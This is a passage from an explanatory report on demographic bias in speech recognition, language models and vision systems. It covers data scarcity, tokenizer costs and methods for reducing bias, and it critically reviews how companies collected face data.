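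Dialects within a language can be even scarcer. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open pretraining datasets. Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream American English.

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for demographic group. Black Americans use African American English to varying degrees, and *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) notes that the dialect differs by region, gender and age. An average error rate for all Black speakers can therefore hide much higher rates among those who use the dialect most. Other groups also share some of its features, such as shortening "test" to "tes'", which some white working-class Southerners and people in Appalachia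 do.

### Hours of audio and errors in Whisper

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's word error rate in each language with the hours of transcribed audio it had trained on in that language. On logarithmic scales, the hours explained 83% of the variation in error rates. The error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in audio.

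On that trend, a language with 100 hours of audio and a 40% error rate would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 hours to reach 10%. Doubling the audio would cut errors by only about 16%. The curve has the same shape as the own-group term in Rolf and colleagues' formula, but it compares different languages rather than one language before and after retraining.

Whisper made more errors in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than expected from the hours of training audio in each language. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model could learn less about these languages from the Indo-European ones that dominate its training data. They also mention differences in data quality and the way the model splits text into tokens as possible causes.

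To test the effect of the amount of data directly, the researchers retrained a medium-sized model on smaller samples of the audio. The table shows some of the resulting word error rates.

| Hours of training audio | English | Average across many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

More audio reduced errors, but the multilingual error rate stayed about three to four times the English rate, much as the theory predicts when a dataset grows but its mix stays the same. The two columns come from different tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

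### Black and white speakers of American English

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, and matched 2,141 audio clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

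Speech recognizers generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the source of the gap in three steps:

1. **Vocabulary.** They listed every word that each recognizer had produced in any transcript. These lists covered 98 to 99% of the words spoken by each group, so missing words could not explain the gap.
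2. **Language models.** The companies' own models were not available, so the researchers ran three public ones on human transcripts of the interviews. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words, so lower is better. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.
3. **Identical phrases.** They found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rates averaged about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers.

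Because the words were the same, the remaining difference had to come from how the phrases sounded. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because the models had been trained on too little audio from Black speakers. They did not retrain a recognizer to test that explanation.

Grammar may still have contributed to the gap. The matched phrases were limited to ones that white speakers also used, which excludes most of the distinctive grammar of African American English. The gap on these phrases was also smaller in absolute terms, at about 10 percentage points instead of 16. GPT-2 had a much higher perplexity on "he a pastor" (305) than on "he's a pastor" (67). Mojarad and Tang later studied 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers and found that leaving out "is" or "are" raised an utterance's error rate more than shortening words like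 "test" did.

The white speakers in the 2020 study came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern US, so regional accents could also have affected the error rates. But the rates closely tracked how much dialect speakers used. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most features of African American English per word, the median error rate was 38%. In Rochester, New York, where they used the fewest, it was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two California sites.

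*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared people from one region, the Pacific Northwest, who all read from the same word list. Across four commercial speech recognition systems, error rates averaged 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. This suggests that region does not explain the whole gap, but the study had only four speakers per group and tested the systems in 2022.

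### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recent speech recognizers make fewer errors, but the racial gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

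The largest Whisper model had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it was less accurate than Qwen's model for both groups, so its smaller gap did not mean it was more accurate for Black speakers.

Many new speech recognizers use a large language model to write the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that these models widened the racial gap, even though they learn mostly from standard written English and so might "correct" dialect into something the speaker did not say. This result fits the earlier finding that the main problem lies in processing the sound.

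A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on a particular accent. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% with the small model to 13.2% with the medium one, then rose to 19.0% with the largest. About half of the largest model's errors were inserted words, often from repeating a phrase over and over.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of them featuring non-native speakers. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. These results concern accent, not race, and choosing the worst accent gives a larger gap than a typical accent would.

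Developers may not notice when a new system gets worse for some speakers. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered a range of accents. Pruning, which removes parts of a trained model so that it needs less computation, does not eliminate the problem either. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found that Black speakers had the highest error rate at every model size and every level of pruning.

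### The same questions in other languages and dialects

On multiple-choice tests, language models now score nearly as well in many languages that are scarce in training data as they do in common ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists several models' scores on MMLU, a multi-subject exam that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. Those models scored 16 to 41 points lower in Yoruba, a West African language, than in Korean. In a newer version of the page, the gap is 1 to 10 points, depending on the model. The newer scores come from running models at the highest reasoning effort, which may account for some of the improvement.

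Other tests also find modest gaps. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages, and accuracy was 4.1 points lower on human translations than in English. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) found that two commercial models reasoned effectively in all 43 languages tested, with some variation. But the test used only 25 questions, so a single wrong answer changes a score by 4 points.

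Choosing the right answer in a language is easier for a model than writing well in it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 for translation quality on common languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. *M-GATE* (2026) reports rapid progress in scarce languages, but it also found that most models did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors across 30 languages.

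Models can also answer the same question less accurately when it is written in a dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted exam questions into several English dialects. On MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points when the questions were converted into African American or Singaporean English. This probably exaggerates the effect of dialect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses that any rewording could undo. Small models such as Gemma-2B had some of the largest drops.

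Converted questions may also differ from the way people really speak. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) instead used 100 excerpts from real interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning identified five grammatical features of the dialect well, scoring 0.91 out of 1. But when asked to continue the conversations, every model used the dialect less than the human speakers did.

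### Facts about different countries

Scarce training data can affect which facts a model can recall as well as which languages it can process. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events around the world and found that they recalled more about countries with larger economies. Basu and colleagues found a similar link between a country's economy and its share of web images, so richer countries probably supply more training text too. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that models were 29.5% more accurate on claims from the Global North than on claims from the Global South.

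However, a region's share of the data does not fully predict how well models recall facts about it. *ListQA* (2026) found that models were worst at recalling facts about Africa and Asia, but did as well on South America as on North America and Europe. Yet *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of text, speech and video datasets on average. *ListQA* had few questions about South America, and they may have covered unusually famous subjects. Models can also learn about a region from text produced elsewhere.

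### How tokenizers split scarce languages

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build this vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. After tens of thousands of merges, common English words are single tokens, while words from a language scarce in the sample remain in several pieces. Script also affects the number of pieces, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Telugu letter.

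*Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites research showing that scarce languages can need up to 15 times as many tokens for the same content. Companies often charge by the token, so a request that costs one cent in English could cost up to 15 cents in another language. It would also take up more of the limited text that a model can process at once. During training, a fixed number of tokens covers less content in these languages.

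Models also tend to be less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on exam questions from five subjects in 16 African languages. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word for all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these relationships were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Languages that split into more tokens usually have less training data too, so these results do not show how much the tokenizer itself reduces accuracy. The reasoning models had the smallest gaps between English and African languages.

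Adding pretraining text in a language does not change how an existing tokenizer splits that language. To change that, developers would have to rebuild or extend the tokenizer's vocabulary. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a study in which giving underserved languages a larger share of the vocabulary reduced their tokens per word by 15 to 30%. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 in 2025, which leaves more room for other languages.

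### Training on different mixes of languages

Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small language models to find out whether adding text in other languages helps or harms a model's performance in a given language. They trained some models only on that language and others on ten more languages as well. They kept each tested language's tokenizer fixed, so changes in how its text was split into tokens could not affect the results.

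They expressed each result as an equivalent amount of text. For example, if a multilingual model with a million tokens of Yoruba performed as well as a Yoruba-only model with 1.33 million, the other languages would have helped as much as 33% more Yoruba text. The table shows average results for the largest models.

| Text in the language | Text added in other languages | Equivalent change in the language's own text |
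|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million, dissimilar languages | +22% |
| 1 million tokens | 100 million, similar languages | +33% |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | +22% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion, similar languages | −63% |

Adding text in other languages helped scarce languages, but much less than the same amount of text in the scarce language would have. In the best case, 100 million added tokens helped as much as about 330,000 tokens of the scarce language. Similarity in grammar predicted the benefit better than shared vocabulary did.

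Adding a billion tokens of text in other languages worsened performance in common languages in every case, even though the researchers had not removed any of the common languages' text. This is probably because a small model has limited capacity, and the added languages used some of it. In the smallest models, the loss was equivalent to removing 88% of the common language's text. The added text also worsened performance in languages that had 10 million tokens of their own, except in the largest models.

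The largest of these models had only about 45 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Whisper's largest version has 1.55 billion. Radford and colleagues found that training on many languages and tasks harmed English recognition in small models, but did no harm and even helped some in large enough ones. The losses that Chang and colleagues measured for common languages may therefore be much smaller in today's models.

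### Gaps that more data may not close

Some dialect gaps shrink with more suitable data. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a classifier to find recordings in the dialect, then fine-tuned a speech recognizer on them. Errors on African American English fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. Anthropic reports that curating better and more representative training data in ten Indian languages improved its models, though it gives no figures and says the models still perform better in English.

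Equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal accuracy. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a speech recognizer trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed unequally across them. In their own tests, larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors caused by particular features of African American English. They recommend training on recordings chosen to include those features.

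A large amount of data can also be nearly useless if its quality is poor. Whisper's training set supposedly contained 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish, yet Whisper translated Welsh badly. Most of this audio was actually English that the language detector had misidentified as Welsh. Across all languages, hours of training data explained only 24% of the variation in translation quality, compared with 83% for speech recognition. Radford and colleagues think language detection errors partly explain the weaker relationship for translation.

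Spelling differences can count as errors even when a speech recognizer has identified the words correctly. Writing "going to" where the human transcript has "gonna" raises the word error rate, so Koenecke and colleagues standardized such spellings before scoring. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing text could cut the measured error rate by up to half on some datasets, often by removing trivial differences such as a space inside a contraction. If transcribers use informal spellings more often for one group, scoring without standardization could create a gap that more training audio would not remove.

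Translated tests can distort measured performance gaps between languages. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark whose creators translated questions and answers separately, so the two no longer fitted together grammatically in languages such as Ukrainian. More training text would not help a model with a badly translated question.

A test can also make the gap look too small. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* compared human and language-model translations of the same questions. On a reading test, 25 models averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the machine translations and 94.1% on the human ones. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for models trained mostly on English. A developer who relied on them could conclude that a language needs no more training data, even though the model still does worse on text that people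 write.

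## Training methods that compensate for scarce groups

Most organizations that build on a pretrained model cannot change its pretraining data, but they can still change how they train the model further and how they use its outputs.

### Reweighting and group DRO

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Suppose a dataset has n examples from G groups, with n_g examples from group g, and let L_g be the average loss on that group. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

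ordinary training: minimize the sum of (n_g ÷ n) × L_g over all groups

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by n ÷ (G × n_g), which makes every group count equally:

reweighting: minimize the sum of (1 ÷ G) × L_g over all groups

Resampling has a similar effect, because it shows the model examples from scarce groups more often. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

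group DRO: minimize the largest L_g

Yang and colleagues explain in *Change is Hard* that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mix of groups in deployment, one where everyone belongs to the worst-served group.

None of these methods adds information about a scarce group. Suppose a dataset has photos of 1,000 people from group A and 50 from group B, and reweighting counts each person in B as heavily as 20 people in A. If 2% of group B wear a certain head covering, 1,000 people from B would include about 20 who wear it. A sample of 50 includes one on average, and there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that it includes none. Extra weight cannot help the model learn about the head covering if nobody in the sample wears it, and if only one person does, the model may memorize that person's photo.

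The same limit applies to anything the model estimates from group B. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so an estimate from 50 people is about 4.5 times as uncertain as one from 1,000. Counting each of the 50 people 20 times gives the same estimate with the same uncertainty.

Reweighting also makes the results depend more on a few people. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 2,000² ÷ (1,000 × 1² + 50 × 20²), or about 190 people, although the dataset has 1,050. What the model learns from both groups together may therefore be less reliable.

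Reweighting can still help if the model has to compromise between groups, because changing the weights changes the compromise. This happens, for instance, when a misleading cue works for the majority and fails for the minority. But large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they don't have to compromise. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's training loss, fails in this situation. If the average training loss is close to zero, the worst group's training loss is too, so group DRO has little left to reduce, even if the model does badly on new people from that group.

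Ending training early, or penalizing large connection strengths more than usual, keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. Combining either method with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

### Which problems the algorithms solve

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms, including ordinary training, on 12 datasets of photos, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They trained over 10,000 models and distinguished four types of subpopulation shift:

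- **Spurious correlation:** a cue predicts the answer in training but not in use, as gender predicts blond hair in CelebA.
- **Class imbalance:** some answers, such as a rare diagnosis, are scarce in training.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some groups are scarce in training.
- **Attribute generalization:** some groups are absent from training.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets. Last-layer retraining trains a network normally, then retrains only its final layer on balanced data.

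| Dataset | Type of shift | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Class and attribute imbalance | 41.7% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.0% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 63.8% |
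| ImageNetBG (photos) | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

The algorithms consistently helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they did little for scarce groups and often made results worse for groups absent from the training data. This suggests they may not fix a demographic gap that comes from scarcity alone.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithms because the researchers gave them no group labels in these results. Methods designed to balance groups could therefore only balance diagnoses, which does not directly address a shortage of patients from one group. Group labels greatly improved methods such as group DRO on average.

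Another experiment suggests why scarcity is harder to fix than spurious correlations or class imbalance. The researchers balanced the data either for the last layer or for the rest of the network, which computes the features that the last layer uses. Balancing the last layer's data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% for spurious correlations and 11.9% for class imbalance, but not for scarce groups, where balancing the data for the rest of the network improved it by 1.1%. A network trained on data from few people in a group may never learn the features that distinguish them, and a new last layer cannot supply those features.

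Pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. This supports the idea that some gaps between groups begin in pretraining, although the collections differed in size as well as diversity.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 60 of them along with 40 healthy people. Its precision is 60%. If retraining leads it to flag 90 ill people and 210 healthy ones, it misses 10 ill patients instead of 40, but its precision falls to 30%.

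Developers can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group without a new algorithm by changing how they choose which version of a model to keep. They usually save several versions during training and keep the one with the highest overall accuracy. On six datasets, the version chosen this way was an average of 15 points less accurate on the worst-performing group than the best available version. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on its worst answer category reduced that gap to 1.8 points, without requiring group labels.

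### Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen dataset

If a model's representation is the problem, developers can try to change it by fine-tuning the whole network. Wang and Russakovsky found that less pretraining bias survives when there is more fine-tuning data. For recognizing earrings, a model pretrained to classify gender became about as fair as a less biased one after fine-tuning on roughly 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly linked to gender in the data, it took about 4,096.

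The composition of the fine-tuning data can matter more than its size. In one experiment on CelebA, researchers raised the share of women among people with a given attribute from 20% to 30% in the fine-tuning data. This cut the bias almost in half and kept the accuracy benefit of pretraining. They advise developers to choose a composition that counteracts the pretrained model's bias, even if it does not match the population the model will serve.

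The same remedy worked when the bias came from a group's scarcity in the pretraining data, but Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer. They cite another study in which bias persisted even after fine-tuning on unbiased data, and they think it persisted because some layers were kept fixed.

Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, propose a method for developers who have group labels for only a small dataset. They first fine-tune the network normally, then train it again with an added term that favors good performance on scarce groups. Each group's weight in that term is proportional to:

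(total labelled examples ÷ examples from the group)^γ, with γ of at least 1

This can favor scarce groups strongly. Blond men make up 1% of CelebA, and even with γ = 1 they would receive about 89% of the weight in a dataset with the same proportions. To discourage the model from memorizing those few photos, the method measures the loss after slightly changing the network's connection strengths in the direction that increases it most. A solution that works only for the exact training photos tends to have a high loss after this change. The method matched or beat the best earlier results on standard benchmarks, and retraining just the last layer was enough on most of them.

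Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested dermatology models on a diverse set of photos with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), the models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and targeted fine-tuning reduced the gap. The review cautions that demographic balance alone does not solve the problem, because datasets also differ in the types of lesion, the cameras used and the way doctors confirm a diagnosis.

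This evidence is encouraging but limited. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, which Daneshjou's team created, is small compared with large X-ray collections. It also reports doubts about the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six skin types but was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined the results of 18 studies and found that accuracy still tended to be higher on lighter skin.

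### Separate thresholds for each group

Developers can also change the score at which a model makes a decision, without changing the model itself. In the earlier face recognition example, a shared threshold of 0.575 produced eleven times as many false matches in group B as in group A, because strangers' scores averaged 0.05, or half a standard deviation, higher in group B. Raising group B's threshold to 0.625 would lower its false match rate to one in a million, the same as group A's.

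The new threshold's effect on false non-matches depends on the scores for photos of the same person. If those scores are also 0.05 higher in group B, both groups have the same false non-match rate, say 1%, at their respective thresholds, and the gaps in both error rates close. If they are no higher than in group A, group B's false non-match rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. In that case the system is worse at telling people in group B apart, and changing the threshold can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other.

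Using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing which group a person belongs to. Police cannot ask an unknown suspect in a video, and software that guesses a person's group from the image will sometimes be wrong. Some people belong to more than one group, and the two photos in a comparison may show people from different groups. Developers also need enough test photos to set each threshold. Fifty people make only 1,225 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

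Separate thresholds can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. US courts apply their strictest form of review when government agencies classify people by race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, so a company may have trouble even collecting the labels it needs. Reweighting and group DRO raise fewer of these problems because they use group labels in training but not when making decisions about people.

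### Recent tests of these methods

Many fairness methods look less impressive when researchers tune the ordinary model just as carefully. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested whether about a dozen methods could improve results for a disadvantaged group without harming any other group. They used seven image datasets and tuned each method separately for each dataset. The table compares some of the methods with well-tuned ordinary training and gives the number of datasets on which each result occurred.

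| Method | Both groups did better | Only the disadvantaged group did better | Both groups did worse | Only the advantaged group did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Group DRO narrowed the gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, but it raised the disadvantaged group's performance on only two. On the others, the gap mostly narrowed because the advantaged group's performance fell more.

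RandAugment randomly rotates, recolors or otherwise alters the training images. It was not designed to reduce bias, but it may work because it adds some variety that reweighting cannot, such as new angles and lighting, though it cannot add new people. The researchers recommend trying it first. However, in their averages, the gap between groups widened slightly on five of the seven datasets, so RandAugment is better for improving everyone's accuracy than for making accuracy equal across groups.

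Several methods worked well on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading cue to a bird's species, but less well on datasets of people. The researchers warn that tests like Waterbirds may make fairness methods look more effective than they are. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that algorithms handle misleading cues much better than scarce groups.

Reweighting also assumes that the group with the fewest examples is the one that needs help. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, tested models that write reports on chest X-rays and found that groups with more examples did not consistently get better results. In one training dataset, White patients were the largest racial group, but no model did best on them. Results were almost always best for Black patients, who were less than half as common. In another dataset, patients over 65 were the largest age group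 but never had the best results, perhaps because their X-rays show more problems to describe.

FairLLaVA is designed to remove information about a patient's demographic group from the model's internal representation. A small classifier learns to predict each patient's age group, race and gender from that representation. Training then adjusts the main model's representation to make those predictions less accurate, while still teaching the model to write good reports. The two steps alternate throughout fine-tuning.

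The next table compares this method with simpler ones. Scores out of 100 measure how well the findings in a generated report match those in the radiologist's report, and each gap is the difference in score between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Method | Racial gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model (LLaVA-Rad) | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
| Reweighting | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 20.8 |
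| Resampling | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 25.6 |
| FairLLaVA | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 28.5 |

Reweighting narrowed all three gaps but lowered the overall score by nearly a third. FairLLaVA narrowed them more and lowered the score much less. However, on a second measure, which counts medically important mistakes, FairLLaVA's racial gap was wider than the existing model's (10.0 versus 8.0). The racial gaps are uncertain because the test set included only 77 examples from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients.

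A training method can achieve its mathematical goal without making a model fairer. Luo and colleagues introduced FairCLIP in 2024. It fine-tunes CLIP with a penalty for differences between a group's distribution of image-text similarity scores and that of the whole population. They reported that this improved both fairness and accuracy in detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, from medical scans.

*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy et al., 2025) could not confirm this. The penalty made the groups' score distributions much more alike. But when it was applied to race, the model's ability to rank patients with glaucoma above those without it fell from 70.1 to 66.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It fell for Asian, Black and white patients, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew from 4.7 points to 7.9. Results varied a lot between training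 runs, so the apparent harm may partly be chance, but there was no sign of the reported benefit.

Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code calculated the penalty differently from the published formula, and that the developers had used the test data to choose their final model. Choosing a model this way tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients. A corrected version of the code did not reliably improve fairness or accuracy either.

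Some newer methods avoid retraining. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, adjust the vectors that a trained CLIP model produces. They find the direction that represents gender by comparing the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They then remove some of each vector's component in that direction, keeping enough to limit the damage to the vector's other content. The method needs no labelled data, but it mainly addresses association bias and cannot teach a model to recognize objects or faces that were rare in its pretraining data.

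### When a fix moves to a new setting

A model that treats groups equally in its developers' tests may not be the best one for the people it will serve. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove when requiring equal error rates in training lowers overall error in deployment. With two groups, it does so if:

majority's share in deployment < (R₀ − c) ÷ (R₀ − R₁)

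Here R₁ and R₀ are the ordinary model's error rates on the majority and the minority, and c is the fair model's error rate on both. The model in the report's first example errs on 2% of the majority and 12% of the minority. If a fair model errs on 6% of each, the limit is (12 − 6) ÷ (12 − 2), or 60%. The fair model therefore has a lower overall error rate in a town where the groups are equally common (6% instead of 7%), but a higher one where the majority makes up 95% of the population (6% instead of 2.5%).

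Someone who cares more about the worst-served group than about overall error would prefer the fair model in both places, since it halves the minority's error rate. The theorem assumes that each group's error rate stays the same in deployment. If those rates change, a model that was fair in training may not be fair in use.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on X-rays from other institutions, including some in Spain and Vietnam. At the original hospital, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinarily trained models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods such as group DRO could close this gap with almost no loss of overall performance.

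Closing the gap sometimes made models worse in other ways. Fairer models had lower precision on some tasks. When identifying healthy X-rays, they also had larger differences between groups in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A doctor who relies on that confidence could then be misled more often about patients from one group than another.

The improvements in fairness did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Overall performance carried over much better, so a hospital could receive a model that was as accurate as promised but still had a gap between groups that its developers thought they had removed.

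Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new hospitals. Choosing a model on that basis may therefore work better than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. The pattern doesn't always hold, so each hospital would still need to check the model's error rates on its own patients, which requires enough local examples from every group.

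## Collecting or generating the missing data

A training method can make better use of the examples a developer has, but it cannot supply missing ones. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data after Gender Shades. In 2019, IBM and Google also sought more varied faces, and both drew criticism for how they obtained the face data.

### Faces from Flickr

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million annotated photos meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. According to IBM's paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), the photos came from YFCC-100M, a large collection of Flickr images. The team described each face using ten coding schemes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that these schemes covered facial measurements, pose and demographics, and that both software and human workers estimated age and gender.

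The photographers had uploaded the pictures under Creative Commons licenses, which allow reuse without payment. But Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that neither they nor the people in the photos had expressly consented to this use. A photographer's license does not mean the person pictured has agreed to become training data. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), IBM responded that the project aimed to improve accuracy and was for research, not commercial use.

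IBM said it would remove photos on request, but Robitzki writes in *Finders Keepers* that the company gave the dataset only to research teams, so people had no way to check whether they were in it. One photographer had more than 1,000 photos in the dataset, and IBM deleted four of them. *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on Exposing.ai, describes a class action that another photographer led against IBM over the use of photos and biometric data without consent.

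As IBM acknowledged, the dataset was also probably somewhat skewed, because its photos came from Flickr, whose users are not representative of the world's population.

### Five-dollar face scans

Google wanted face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work for people of all skin tones. Workers employed by the staffing firm Randstad collected face scans for the project by offering people $5 gift cards. Former workers told the New York Daily News that teams had targeted homeless people in Atlanta, college students and people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles, according to Vice's *Google Is Investigating Why It Trained Facial Recognition on Dark-Skinned Homeless People*.

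Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) summarizes allegations from workers, who said they had called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign a consent form without reading it. One said they were told to approach homeless people as the group least likely to talk to the media.

It is unclear how much Google knew. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that, according to one unnamed source, no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on Black homeless people. Google suspended the program, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

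People from a group that is underrepresented in the data may not benefit from contributing photos of their faces, even if the technology improves. Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* quotes the law professor Woody Hartzog, who said that face recognition can do great harm when it is inaccurate but becomes more oppressive as it gets more accurate.

### A dataset built on consent

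Sony AI spent about three years building the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it described in Nature in 2025. The dataset has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*), who come from 81 countries or regions (Scimex, *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*).

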